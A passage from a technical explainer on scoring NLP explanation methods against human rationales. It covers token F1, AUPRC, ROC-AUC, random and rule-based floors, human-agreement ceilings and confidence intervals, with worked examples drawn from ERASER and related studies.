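Ties may explain a strange result in the ERASER paper. For the two datasets with the longest texts, DeYoung and colleagues used a classifier without BERT and compared three kinds of importance scores with random ones. The table gives the AUPRC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency for each.

| Dataset | Scores | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
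| Evidence Inference | Attention | 0.506 | −0.002 | −0.023 |
| Evidence Inference | Gradient | 0.016 | 0.046 | −0.138 |
| Evidence Inference | LIME | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.128 |
| Evidence Inference | Random | 0.014 | −0.001 | −0.026 |
| BoolQ | Attention | 0.525 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| BoolQ | Gradient | 0.072 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| BoolQ | LIME | 0.073 | 0.028 | −0.154 |
| BoolQ | Random | 0.074 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

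On Evidence Inference, attention has an AUPRC more than 30 times as high as that of any other method. Taken at face value, this means the attention weights identified the evidence very well in medical articles averaging 4,761 tokens, even though the classifier performed poorly, with an F1 of 0.429.

Tied attention weights are another possible explanation for the published AUPRC of 0.506. A random ranking scores roughly the prevalence, so p is probably near 0.014. If all the weights in each article were tied and the software joined the points with straight lines, the tie formula would give an expected AUPRC of (1 + 0.014) ÷ 2, or 0.507. The formula also works for an average over many articles, because the average of (1 + p) ÷ 2 depends only on the average of p.

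Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also fit this explanation. If all the weights were tied, the choice of "top" tokens would be arbitrary, and removing them should affect the prediction about as much as removing random tokens. On Evidence Inference, attention and random scores get almost identical results on both metrics. Removing the tokens ranked highest by the gradient scores, which have an AUPRC near chance, affects the prediction more.

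BoolQ fits less well. With p near 0.074, the formula gives 0.537, but the published figure is 0.525. The straight-line area is very sensitive to the top of the ranking. If just one unmarked token scored higher than an otherwise tied text, the curve would drop to zero precision before rising to p, and the area would fall from (1 + p) ÷ 2 to p ÷ 2. If this happened in just 2 or 3 of every 100 BoolQ texts, the average would fall to 0.525. But because the explanation can be adjusted in this way to fit the published figure, the match is weaker evidence for it.

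This is an inference from published averages, not a finding by DeYoung and colleagues, and a close numerical match doesn't prove that the weights were tied. The paper doesn't specify how the team joined the points. ferret labels its straight-line AUPRC "ERASER", which suggests that its developers understood the benchmark's metric this way, but ferret is a separate program. Rounding could have produced ties. Attention divided evenly over 4,761 tokens gives each a weight of about 0.0002, which rounds to zero at three decimal places, but nothing in the paper indicates that the weights were rounded. Counting the distinct attention weights in each article and recomputing the area with steps would settle the question.

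DeYoung and colleagues concluded from ERASER's results that attention does better on AUPRC, and took this as a sign of closer agreement with people. Without Evidence Inference and BoolQ, the evidence is much more mixed. Attention has the highest AUPRC of the three methods on Movie Reviews, MultiRC and CoS-E, while LIME has the highest on FEVER and e-SNLI.

### Averaging over texts or pooling the tokens

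A researcher can compute an area for each text and average the areas, or put the tokens from all texts into a single ranking and compute one area. EvalxNLP averages over texts. When the area for each text is its average precision, the result is called mean average precision (MAP), because it averages first over the reference tokens in each text and then over the texts. The term comes from research on search engines, where each query has its own ranked list of documents.

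Pooling requires scores that are comparable across texts, and importance scores often aren't. Suppose one text has three tokens with attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the annotator marked the first. Another has fourteen tokens, and the one marked token has a weight of 0.09 while the other thirteen have 0.07 each. The marked token ranks first in each text, so MAP is 1. In the pooled ranking, the second text's marked token comes fourth, behind two unmarked tokens from the first text, and average precision falls to 0.75. The drop reflects the difference in length, since attention weights add up to 1 in each text and are therefore smaller on average in longer texts.

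Pooling avoids averaging scores from groups with different sizes and shares of positives, according to the documentation for nicetoolbox, which evaluates predictions for video frames. Averaging over texts has this weakness. If a text has one reference token, its average precision is 1 divided by that token's rank, so moving from first place to second lowers the score by 0.5. If every token is marked, any ranking scores 1. The mean over a dataset of short texts can therefore be noisy, and a few heavily marked texts can raise it.

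Even so, averaging is usually the better choice for importance scores, as it is for token F1. Averaging again requires leaving out texts with an empty rationale. Pooling would keep their tokens in the ranking as possible errors, but whether they counted as errors would depend on how their scores compared with those from other texts.

### How ROC-AUC differs

Some researchers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the share of unmarked tokens wrongly selected at each cut-off. This area, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen reference token scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counting as half.

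The invented review has 3 reference tokens and 7 unmarked ones, which makes 21 pairs. "Moving" scores higher than all 7 unmarked tokens, "truly" scores higher than 6 and "ending" scores higher than 4. ROC-AUC is therefore 17 ÷ 21, or 0.81.

Each wrongly ordered pair lowers ROC-AUC by the same amount, but mistakes near the top of the ranking lower average precision more. If "slow" and "moving" swapped places, average precision would fall by 0.167, from 0.722 to 0.556. If "ending" swapped places with "the", just below it, average precision would fall by only 0.024. Either swap would lower ROC-AUC by 0.048.

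ROC-AUC can look good when annotators marked very little of a long text. Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens, and an explanation ranks its ten reference tokens 51st to 60th. Each ranks above 940 of the 990 unmarked tokens, so ROC-AUC is 0.95, but average precision is only 0.10. Both numbers describe the ranking correctly. It is far better than chance, since 0.10 is ten times the prevalence, but a reader who started at the top would see 50 unmarked tokens before the first marked one.

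Irrelevant text can also raise ROC-AUC. If the invented review had ten more unmarked words, all scored lower than the existing words, ROC-AUC would rise from 0.81 to 0.92, while average precision would stay at 0.722.

These examples support the common advice to prefer AUPRC when positives are rare, but *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC* (2024) disputes that advice as a general rule. It argues for choosing a metric based on how people will use the model and the consequences of its errors. For explanations, the case for AUPRC depends on readers paying most attention to the highest-ranked words. The two metrics diverge more when positives are rare, but rarity alone doesn't determine which is more useful.

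ROC-AUC is easier to compare with chance than average precision is, because a random ranking scores 0.5 on average, whatever the prevalence. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) reports ROC-AUC alongside average precision and recall among the top k tokens. For an ordinary sentiment classifier on SST, attention weights from the top layer had a ROC-AUC of 0.356, so they ranked marked words lower than chance would. To compare an average precision of 0.356 with chance, a reader would also need to know what proportion of words the annotators had marked.

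ROC-AUC's fixed chance level of 0.5 also helps in interpreting the results for LIME-LLM, which has Claude rewrite parts of a text. Mihaila and colleagues chose ROC-AUC as their primary metric and report that LIME-LLM beats ordinary LIME by 34% on SST-2, 87% on HateXplain and 135% on CoLA. LIME-LLM scores 0.598 on CoLA, so LIME must have scored about 0.25, far below chance. Reversing LIME's ranking would give about 0.75, which is better than LIME-LLM. A score as low as 0.25 suggests a systematic error, such as the scores having the wrong sign for the class in question. The 135% improvement is therefore due more to the weak baseline than to the new method. On SST-2, LIME-LLM scores 0.681 and Integrated Gradients 0.665, a small gap for a test on 50 texts.

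Mihaila and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, and expect different methods to score well on it. They argue that LIME tends to isolate single words, which suits sparse human marks. LIME-LLM spreads importance over whole phrases, so its top-ranked words include more words that the annotators did not mark. If they are right, a gap between the two metrics may partly reflect the annotators' habit of marking single words or phrases.

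### What the area leaves out

AUPRC and ROC-AUC depend only on how the scores rank the tokens. In the invented review, "moving" scores 0.50 and "slow" scores 0.30. Changing these scores to 0.99 and 0.23, or to 0.24 and 0.23, would preserve the ranking and leave both metrics unchanged. Yet the first explanation would attribute the prediction almost entirely to "moving", while the second would give the two words nearly equal weight. A display that shades words by their scores would look very different in each case.

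Many displays don't show a ranking. A moderation tool might highlight only the top three words. Its users couldn't tell whether "ending" ranked sixth or tenth, but average precision would be 0.722 in the first case and 0.656 in the second. For such a tool, precision among the three highlighted words measures more directly what users see. AUPRC is more useful for comparing methods before anyone has decided how many words to show.

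## Judging whether a score is high

The explanation of the invented review has a token F1 of 0.67 at k = 3 and an average precision of 0.72. To judge whether either score is high, we need to know what a method could score without looking at the model (the floor) and how well people's rationales match one another (the ceiling).

### What a random ranking scores

Suppose a text has n tokens, r of them in the reference rationale, and we pick k tokens at random. Each pick is a reference token with probability r/n, so we expect kr/n matches. Putting this into the F1 formula gives:

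expected F1 = 2kr ÷ (n(k + r))

For the invented review at k = 3, the F1 expected by chance is 18 ÷ 60, or 0.30. It rises with k, to 0.40 at k = 6 and 0.46 when we select the whole text. The explanation has the same F1 at k = 3 and k = 6, so it beats chance by more at k = 3.

A score on a single short text is weak evidence that an explanation does better than chance. There are 120 ways to choose three tokens from ten, and 22 of them include at least two of the three marked words. A random selection therefore equals or beats the explanation's F1 about 18% of the time.

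Researchers usually use prevalence as the chance baseline for average precision. They seem to assume that a random ranking spreads the reference tokens evenly, so that precision is about equal to prevalence at every rank. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, shows that prevalence only approximates the expected score of a random ranking. With five items, two of them relevant, the mean average precision over all ten possible placements of the relevant items is 0.593, compared with a prevalence of 0.40.

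The approximation fails because average precision uses only the ranks that hold a reference token. If a reference token comes first, precision there is 1, whatever the prevalence. The exact floor takes four steps:

1. The probability that rank i holds a reference token is r/n.
2. If it does, the i − 1 ranks above it hold a random sample of the other n − 1 tokens, of which r − 1 are reference tokens. On average, (i − 1)(r − 1)/(n − 1) of the tokens above are reference tokens.
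3. The expected precision at that rank is therefore [1 + (i − 1)(r − 1)/(n − 1)] ÷ i.
4. Multiply this by r/n, add up the results for all n ranks, and divide by r, because average precision is a mean over the r reference tokens.

Writing H_n for the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, the result is:

expected average precision = (1/n) × [H_n + (r − 1)/(n − 1) × (n − H_n)]

For the invented review, H_10 is 2.93 and the floor is 0.45, which is higher than the prevalence of 0.30. The explanation's score of 0.72 is still above the floor, but 11 of the 120 possible placements of the reference tokens (9%) would give a score at least as high.

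The table shows how the floor approaches the prevalence as texts get longer.

| Tokens in the text | Floor with 10% marked | Floor with 30% marked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

Bestgen found that the expected average precision of a random ranking differs from prevalence by less than 0.01 once there are at least 600 items. Prevalence is therefore a reasonable chance baseline for long texts such as whole film reviews, but a poor one for short texts such as social media posts and single sentences. Resta (2012), in *On the Expected Average Precision of the Random Ranker*, had already reported a closed formula for the expected value. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, prove a more general formula for rankings cut off at any rank and derive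 the variance.

These formulas apply to the step-wise area. Other ways of joining the points have their own floors, which *On the Null Distribution of the Precision and Recall Curve* derives. A simpler approach, which works with any metric, is to shuffle the method's scores among the tokens of each text, rerun the same scoring code, and average over many shuffles. Unlike drawing fresh random numbers, shuffling preserves any ties. If tied attention weights caused the strange AUPRC on Evidence Inference in ERASER, shuffled weights would have scored just as high and revealed the problem.

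### Simple rules as floors

A random ranking is easy to beat because annotators seldom mark words like "the" and "of". The invented review has five content words ("slow", "start", "ending", "truly" and "moving"), which include all three marked tokens. Choosing three of the five at random gives an expected F1 of 0.60. Ranking the five in random order, ahead of everything else, gives an expected average precision of 0.73, so avoiding function words is enough to match the explanation's 0.72 on this text.

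A rule based on position can do even better. Ranking the tokens from last to first gives the same F1 as the explanation at k = 3 and an average precision of 0.92. After seeing the marks, it is easy to find a rule that works, so a researcher should choose the rule using other texts. Ranking from last to first is worth trying for reviews, where the verdict often comes at the end.

A word list is another natural baseline for sentiment and hate speech. A list of positive words that included "moving" but not "truly" or "ending" would get an F1 of 0.50. Rules like these don't use the classifier, so if an explanation method can't beat them, its score gives no evidence that access to the model helped it find the words people mark.

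### Setting a ceiling from human agreement

The usual ceiling for a score is how well one person's marks match another's. *Rule Writing or Annotation*, an older study of marking noun phrases, compared seven annotators with a standard reference and found F-measures from 84% to 93%. It describes these figures as effectively an upper bound for any system trained on the annotators' data.

A system can match a consensus better than individual people match each other, so agreement between people is not always an upper limit on a system's score. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) gives an example from a different task, in which four people and an automatic judge labelled 168 images. The human pairs had an average kappa of 0.531. The judge's kappa was between 0.532 and 0.581 against each person, but 0.729 against the majority, higher than for any pair of people. The judge's labels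 were the same in both comparisons, but taking a majority had removed some of the individual annotators' quirks and mistakes from the reference.

The same thing can happen with rationales. In the invented review, the explanation's F1 is 0.67 against the majority vote of the three annotators, while the annotators average 0.62 against one another. Against the annotators one at a time, the explanation averages 0.58, slightly below their 0.62, so its higher score against the majority doesn't mean it does better than a person.

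For a human score to be a fair ceiling, the person and the method must do the same task. One way to arrange this is to hold out one annotator, build the reference from the others, and score both the held-out annotator and the method against it. This also avoids the inflation in ERASER's agreement figures.

A method can still exceed a fair ceiling. It may have learned to apply the annotation guidelines more consistently than any one annotator did, or the researcher may have given it the true length of each rationale. A method that exceeds the ceiling is closer to the reference than a typical annotator is, but it hasn't necessarily found better evidence than people did.

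AUPRC needs an extra step, because one person's marks do not rank the tokens. We can average two annotators' marks, use the averages as token scores, and test them against the third annotator's marks. In the invented review, with each annotator as the reference in turn and ties broken at random, this gives a mean average precision of 0.734. The explanation's mean against the same three references is 0.731, practically the same. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) addresses this problem more generally, using a simulation to turn annotators' labels into a believable level for average precision, F1 or any other metric. According to the paper, two datasets with the same overall agreement can differ in how reliably they rank systems, depending on whether annotators disagree about the most important items.

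Verbal labels are a poor substitute for a measured ceiling. Researchers often call a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate" regardless of the task. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) argues against such universal labels, partly because strongly negative values may be impossible with more than two annotators.

### ERASER's scores beside random ones

DeYoung and colleagues reported a random baseline, which they computed by assigning random scores to the tokens and averaging the results over ten runs. The table gives the AUPRC for the five datasets on which they used a BERT-based classifier.

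| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

Raw scores are highest on CoS-E, but the results there are probably the worst, because LIME and the gradient method both score below a random baseline and attention scores only 0.012 above it. On FEVER, attention and gradients score slightly below random.

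LIME's raw score is slightly higher on CoS-E (0.544) than on e-SNLI (0.513). But its score is 0.050 below chance on CoS-E and 0.156 above chance on e-SNLI. A reader comparing only the raw scores would wrongly conclude that LIME agrees with people better on CoS-E.

The formula for short texts accounts for the e-SNLI floor quite well. A text with 20 tokens, 5 of them marked, has an expected average precision of 0.35, close to the published 0.357 and well above the prevalence of 0.25. The formula doesn't fit CoS-E, where texts average 28 tokens with about 27% marked. That should also give a floor of about 0.35, but the published floor is 0.594. DeYoung and colleagues put each question and its five answer choices into one prompt. If they calculated AUPRC over the question alone, the seven or eight marked tokens would make up about half the text, and the floor would be near 0.6. The paper does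 not specify whether they did this, so measuring the floor is safer than reconstructing it from published averages.

The CoS-E classifier also chose the right answer only 48.7% of the time. If the evaluation included its wrong predictions, about half of the explanations were for a different answer from the one the annotators justified.

Subtracting the floor makes scores easier to compare across datasets, but the datasets still differ in the unit of annotation and in how much annotators disagree. A method that scores 0.15 above the floor may be close to the ceiling on one dataset and far below it on another.

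*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compares eight explanation methods on Movie Reviews but doesn't report the floor, the score that random explanations would get. SHAP has the highest AUPRC, 0.290, and the other seven are between 0.245 and 0.256. The paper takes SHAP's results to show that "its explanations align closely with human intuition". If about 9% of the tokens are marked, the floor for step-wise areas would be near 0.10, and all eight methods would be well above it. ERASER's random scores reached 0.259 on the same collection, but they came from the test reviews, which are more densely marked than most reviews in the full dataset that *EvalxNLP* used.

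### Language models' explanations of their own answers

In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle asked language models to classify a text and then list the words or passages that supported the answer. They tested versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They compared the lists with human rationales only when the model's answer was correct.

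They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa instead of F1, partly because F1 makes no allowance for chance. The two are closely related. For a single text with marked and unmarked tokens, some algebra gives:

kappa = (F1 − expected random F1) ÷ (1 − expected random F1)

In the invented review at k = 3, kappa is (0.67 − 0.30) ÷ 0.70, or 0.52. Brandl and Eberle's main plausibility results have no separate row for random selections, but a kappa of 0 already represents chance agreement. The results don't include a stronger baseline, such as a word list.

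| Task | Average length in tokens | Kappa with human rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of English review snippets | 21 | Mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labour: abusive working and living conditions | 945 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12–0.17 |
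| Evidence for claims about climate change | 200 | 0.12–0.24 |

The forced labour rows use the same collection of 989 news articles, so their scores differ largely because of what the models had to find. Brandl and Eberle point out that overtime and violence have distinctive keywords, such as "hours" and "sexual", while signs of vulnerability are harder to spot.

For the climate claims, agreement between annotators also gives a ceiling. The three annotators' average pairwise kappa was 0.36, which makes Gemma's 0.24, the best model result, look much better than it would alone. The comparison somewhat overstates Gemma's performance, though, because the models were scored against the combined marks of all three annotators, and a consensus is usually easier to match than an individual. For the forced labour articles, the only published human agreement on rationales is an overlap ratio of 0.73.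 If this is the ratio for whole selections, it corresponds to an F1 of about 0.84, which suggests a ceiling far above any of the models' scores, but an overlap ratio and a kappa shouldn't be compared without conversion.

### Evidence for medical diagnosis codes

Hospitals assign standard codes to the diagnoses in a patient's record. For *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025), medical professionals marked the evidence for each code in 150 hospital discharge summaries. The summaries average 1,691 tokens and about 15 codes.

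The study compares rationales from three sources. The first was language models, which received a code and had to find the supporting passages. The second was three trained classifiers (LAAT, PLM-ICD and CAML), which supplied the 200 tokens with the highest attention weights. The third was an existing dataset that links medical terms in the text, such as "T2DM", to diagnoses, which Li and colleagues describe as "naive". The table gives F1 for exact matches of tokens and of whole spans.

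| Source of the rationales | Token F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.301 | 0.216 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.278 | 0.186 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.206 | 0.135 |
| Linked medical terms | 0.063 | 0.103 |
| LAAT attention | 0.050 | 0.007 |
| PLM-ICD attention | 0.043 | 0.005 |
| CAML attention | 0.031 | 0.001 |

The main results don't include a random baseline, but the linked terms serve as a simple baseline instead. All three sets of attention weights score lower than the linked terms, even though Li and colleagues think the comparison underestimates the linked terms. The two datasets use different coding schemes, so a mention of a fall can have a different code in each.

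The published averages imply that annotators marked about 13 tokens per code. If the classifiers selected 200 tokens per code, as the study's notation suggests, random selection would have an expected F1 of about 0.015, so the attention weights do better than chance. Even a perfect ranking could reach only about 0.12, because 200 tokens is some 15 times as many as the annotators marked. Li and colleagues conclude from the low scores that the attention-based rationales do not align with human explanations, but much of the gap between attention and the language models could come from the 200-token cut-off.

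One result in the study also contradicts the old upper-bound rule. Li and colleagues trained a smaller model on rationales written by Gemini 2 Flash. On the 50 most common codes, the smaller model had a higher span F1 than Gemini (0.265 vs. 0.182) but a lower token F1 (0.218 vs. 0.294). The researchers suggest that Gemini sometimes misses a passage, while the smaller model learns the pattern from many examples and applies it more consistently.

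### How much a score could change with different texts

Test sets with human rationales are often small, so a different sample of texts could give a noticeably different score. Researchers can estimate this variation with the bootstrap. They randomly draw as many texts as the test set contains, with replacement, so some texts appear more than once and others not at all. They then compute the score on this new sample. After repeating the process several thousand times, they take the middle 95% of the scores as a confidence interval.

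Resampling should draw whole texts rather than individual tokens, because the tokens in a text share a ranking, a prediction and a set of annotators. Treating 50 texts of 20 tokens as 1,000 independent observations would make the interval much too narrow. Sometimes even a text is too small a unit, because several examples come from the same document. The MultiRC test set in ERASER has 4,848 examples but only 83 source documents, since each document has several questions and each question has several answers. A researcher should resample these documents, which will give a wider interval than resampling the examples.

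The 95% interval for a mean over texts extends about 1.96 × s ÷ √N on either side of the mean, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and N is the number of texts. DeYoung and colleagues give a spread for each of their human agreement figures, apparently a standard deviation across documents. BoolQ's F1 of 0.617 has a spread of 0.227 over 199 documents, so its interval is about 0.59 to 0.65. FEVER's interval, from only 24 documents, is roughly 0.79 to 0.95. Human agreement ceilings therefore need intervals as much as method scores do. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends reporting them.

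To compare two methods, the researcher should run both on the same texts and take the difference in score for each text. Some texts are hard for every method, and subtracting removes this shared variation. Suppose each method's F1 has a standard deviation of 0.23 across texts, and the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.8. For an observed difference of 0.03, the 95% interval would exclude zero with about 90 shared texts. With separate samples, it would take about 450 texts per method. Each method's own interval still includes the shared variation, so overlapping intervals do not show that the difference between two methods is due to chance.

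With only 50 texts, small gaps are hard to interpret even with pairing. In the same example, the interval would extend 0.04 on either side of the observed difference. Testing on more datasets also helps, because a larger sample from one collection can't show whether a result holds elsewhere. Carterette and Allan, writing about search engines, argue that studies of evaluation methods should use several datasets, several subsets of the data, and hypothesis tests against baselines.

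An error bar is only useful if readers know what varied. Brandl and Eberle's error bars show the standard deviation over three random seeds, so they measure how much the results change when the same models run again on the same texts. They can be tiny even when a new sample of texts would change the score considerably. Resampling texts keeps the same annotators, so it doesn't measure how much a new group would change the result, and two or three people per text are too few to estimate that well.

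### What to report with a score

A paper that reports token F1 or AUPRC against human rationales should state:

- the exact dataset version, the number of texts and source documents, their average length, and the share of tokens marked
- who marked the texts, what instructions they had, and how the researchers combined their marks
- which class the explanations concern, and which texts the researchers left out
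- how they merged word pieces and treated negative scores
- the cut-off rule for F1, or the way of computing the area and handling ties for AUPRC
- whether the score is a mean over texts or pooled
- the score of a random ranking and of at least one simple rule, from the same code
- human agreement on the same metric, against a comparable reference
- a confidence interval from resampling texts or documents, and paired differences between methods

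## Why agreement with people does not show what the model used

An explanation can score far above a random ranking, and close to the human ceiling, without showing what the model used. A researcher who concludes from a high score that the explanation is faithful has to assume that the model relied on the words people marked, when the explanation was supposed to show which words it relied on.

Each text involves two unknowns: whether the model used the marked evidence, and whether the explanation shows what the model used.

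| | The explanation shows what the model used | The explanation shows something else |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the marked words | High agreement | Low agreement |
| The model used other words | Low agreement | High agreement, if the highlighted words merely look right |

In the invented review, suppose the classifier predicts "positive" mainly because of the word "but", which was more common in the positive reviews it learned from. A faithful explanation ranks "but" first and scores badly because the annotator did not mark that word, while an unfaithful explanation that highlights "truly moving" scores well. If the classifier had relied on "moving" instead, that second explanation would have been nearly right, but its score would have been the same.

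With real texts, a model can use some marked words and some unmarked ones, but the score is just as ambiguous. When DeYoung and colleagues introduced ERASER, they acknowledged that agreement with human rationales does not establish whether the model relied on them.

### When agreement counts against an explanation

Suppose that in 60% of texts, a model uses the evidence annotators marked. A faithful explanation method identifies what the model used, so it agrees with the annotators in 60% of texts. An unfaithful method that picks words people would be likely to mark, regardless of what the model used, might agree in 90%, and a benchmark based on agreement would rank it above the faithful method.

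Suppose we have an explanation from one of these two methods, each equally likely, and it agrees with the annotators. The probability that it came from the faithful method is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9), or 40%, down from 50% before we saw the agreement. If it disagrees with the annotators, the probability is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. If a method agrees on nine texts out of ten, and the texts are independent, it is almost ten times as likely to be the unfaithful method as the faithful one.

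Agreement with people is evidence that an explanation is faithful only if the model uses the evidence people marked more often than an unfaithful method would highlight it. If the unfaithful method is nearly random and agrees with people in only 20% of texts, one agreeing text raises the probability of faithfulness from 50% to 75%. Beating a random baseline is therefore evidence against random highlighting, but not against an explanation that matches human rationales for reasons unrelated to what the model used.

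*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes a related argument about language models used to explain people's choices. Wang argues that a plausible reason isn't enough, because a system could predict a choice and then write a convincing reason for it without identifying what caused it. Evaluators have to rule out such "rationalizers" before they credit a system with an explanation.

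The same test would work for importance scores. A researcher could use a system with no access to the classifier to highlight the evidence, then score its highlights with the same code. Mihaila's results on SST-2 allow a rough comparison. Claude, working from the text alone, reached an F1 of 0.66, while the best established explanation method, which had access to the classifier, reached 0.350. The two figures come from different texts, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but good agreement clearly doesn't require access to the classifier.

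### A model that often doesn't need the question

Models can also reach correct answers without evidence that people would consider essential. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this on RACE, a reading comprehension dataset in which a model answers multiple-choice questions about a document. They trained a BERT model on the complete examples, and it reached 65.7% accuracy on the development set. They then replaced the questions with empty strings and ran the same model again.

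The model kept 64.0% of its original predictions, including 68.4% of the correct ones and 55.4% of the wrong ones. For most of the predictions it kept, its confidence fell by less than 0.1. With four options, an unrelated second choice would match the first about a quarter of the time, so coincidence explains only part of the 64.0%.

A person can't sensibly answer a question without reading it, so an annotator would treat the question as essential. A faithful explanation of this model might give the question very little importance and therefore score badly. The experiment doesn't prove that the model ignored the question when it was present, because the model may have used it and fallen back on the document and the options only once it was removed. However, the small changes in confidence suggest that the question often added little.

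Ju and colleagues also describe researchers who used human judgment to argue for their own method. These researchers compared explanations of the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a restaurant review. Only their method scored "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, which they gave as a reason to prefer it. But a classifier could easily have missed the meaning of "used to be", in which case a faithful explanation should not have shown it as negative.

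### Methods that rank differently on the two tests

In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues measured both agreement with people and faithfulness for several explanation methods on the same classifiers. Each classifier used the same evidence regardless of which method explained it, so any difference in scores comes from the methods.

On Movie Reviews, attention had a much higher AUPRC than LIME (0.417 compared with 0.280), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 compared with 0.129). Although LIME's agreement with human rationales was little better than random, removing its top words lowered the predicted probability about three times as much as removing random words.

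The table shows the order of the methods by AUPRC, followed by their comprehensiveness, for the five datasets with a BERT-based classifier.

| Dataset | Order by AUPRC, best first | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Attention, gradient, LIME | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| MultiRC | Attention, gradient, LIME | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | Attention, gradient, LIME | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
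| FEVER | LIME, attention, gradient | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| e-SNLI | LIME, gradient, attention | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

LIME always ranks first on comprehensiveness, followed by gradients and then attention. AUPRC reverses this order on three datasets and matches it on e-SNLI. So agreement and faithfulness can go together, but a researcher could not have predicted from the AUPRC scores alone which method would do best on comprehensiveness.

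The evidence from CoS-E is weak because attention's AUPRC there was close to random. On Evidence Inference and BoolQ, attention also scored higher than LIME on AUPRC and lower on comprehensiveness, but its AUPRC on those datasets may be an artefact of tied scores.

### Scoring human rationales as explanations

An explanation that agreed perfectly with the annotators would select exactly the words they marked, so we can find out how faithful it would be by scoring the human rationales themselves for faithfulness. Carton and colleagues did this on six datasets with logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM (a neural network that reads a text in order) and RoBERTa (a successor to BERT).

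They defined sufficiency so that a high score is good, the reverse of ERASER's version:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(whole text) − p(marked words alone))

Human rationales did not reliably score well on sufficiency or comprehensiveness. RoBERTa was the most accurate model on all six datasets, but on five of them the human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests. Their comprehensiveness, however, was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa and very low for the simpler models. Token F1 can't measure any of these differences, because a human rationale compared with itself gets a perfect score for every model.

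Some sufficiency scores are low because annotators left out necessary words. For a FEVER claim about the year the album *No Way Out* was released, the annotators' evidence omitted the album's title, and its sufficiency was 0.005. Other low scores have a different cause. In an e-SNLI example, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying down" on it in the other. Removing the marked words "sits" and "laying" lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.999, so the prediction depended on them. But keeping only those two words gave a sufficiency of 0.002. Carton and colleagues consider the marked words sufficient and attribute the low score to the model's failure to learn that they conflict.

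Scores also depend on what the model predicts when it has no text at all. In WikiAttack, the comment "makes sense . have a good one ." contains no attack and has no marked words. This empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971, because RoBERTa predicts "no attack" even for an empty input. To correct for this, Carton and colleagues compare each score with the "null difference":

null difference = max(0, p(whole text) − p(empty text))

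normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of an empty rationale) ÷ null difference

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness ÷ null difference

Normalised sufficiency and normalised comprehensiveness are both limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose a model gives its predicted label a probability of 0.95 for the whole text, 0.80 for an empty text, 0.83 for the marked words alone and 0.86 for the unmarked words alone. Sufficiency is 0.88, which seems high, but an empty rationale would score 0.85. The null difference is 0.95 − 0.80, or 0.15, so normalised sufficiency is 0.03 ÷ 0.15, or 0.20. Comprehensiveness is 0.09, which seems low, but its normalised value is 0.09 ÷ 0.15, or 0.60.

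After this correction, the rationales for harmless WikiAttack comments were barely more informative than an empty rationale. In FEVER, most of the gap in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims disappeared, which means the gap had mainly reflected the model's default prediction. Similar gaps in Movie Reviews and MultiRC remained. Normalisation makes scores easier to compare between models and classes, but the scores can still change substantially during training, even after accuracy levels off.

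The words people mark can be good evidence for a label without being the evidence a particular model used. When Carton and colleagues gave RoBERTa only the marked words of MultiRC examples, its accuracy rose, although the sufficiency score was just 0.85. On four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate with the marked words alone than with the full text in at least one of two versions of the test (with or without retraining on the shortened texts). The unmarked text evidently influenced its predictions, sometimes for the worse.

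Human rationales can also contain more evidence than a model needs. When Carton and colleagues removed marked words at random in Movie Reviews, WikiAttack and SST, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness fell quickly. They interpret this as redundancy, with several marked words supporting the same label. A model could rely on only one or two of these words, and an explanation that faithfully showed this would have low recall.

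### Could the faithfulness metrics be wrong?

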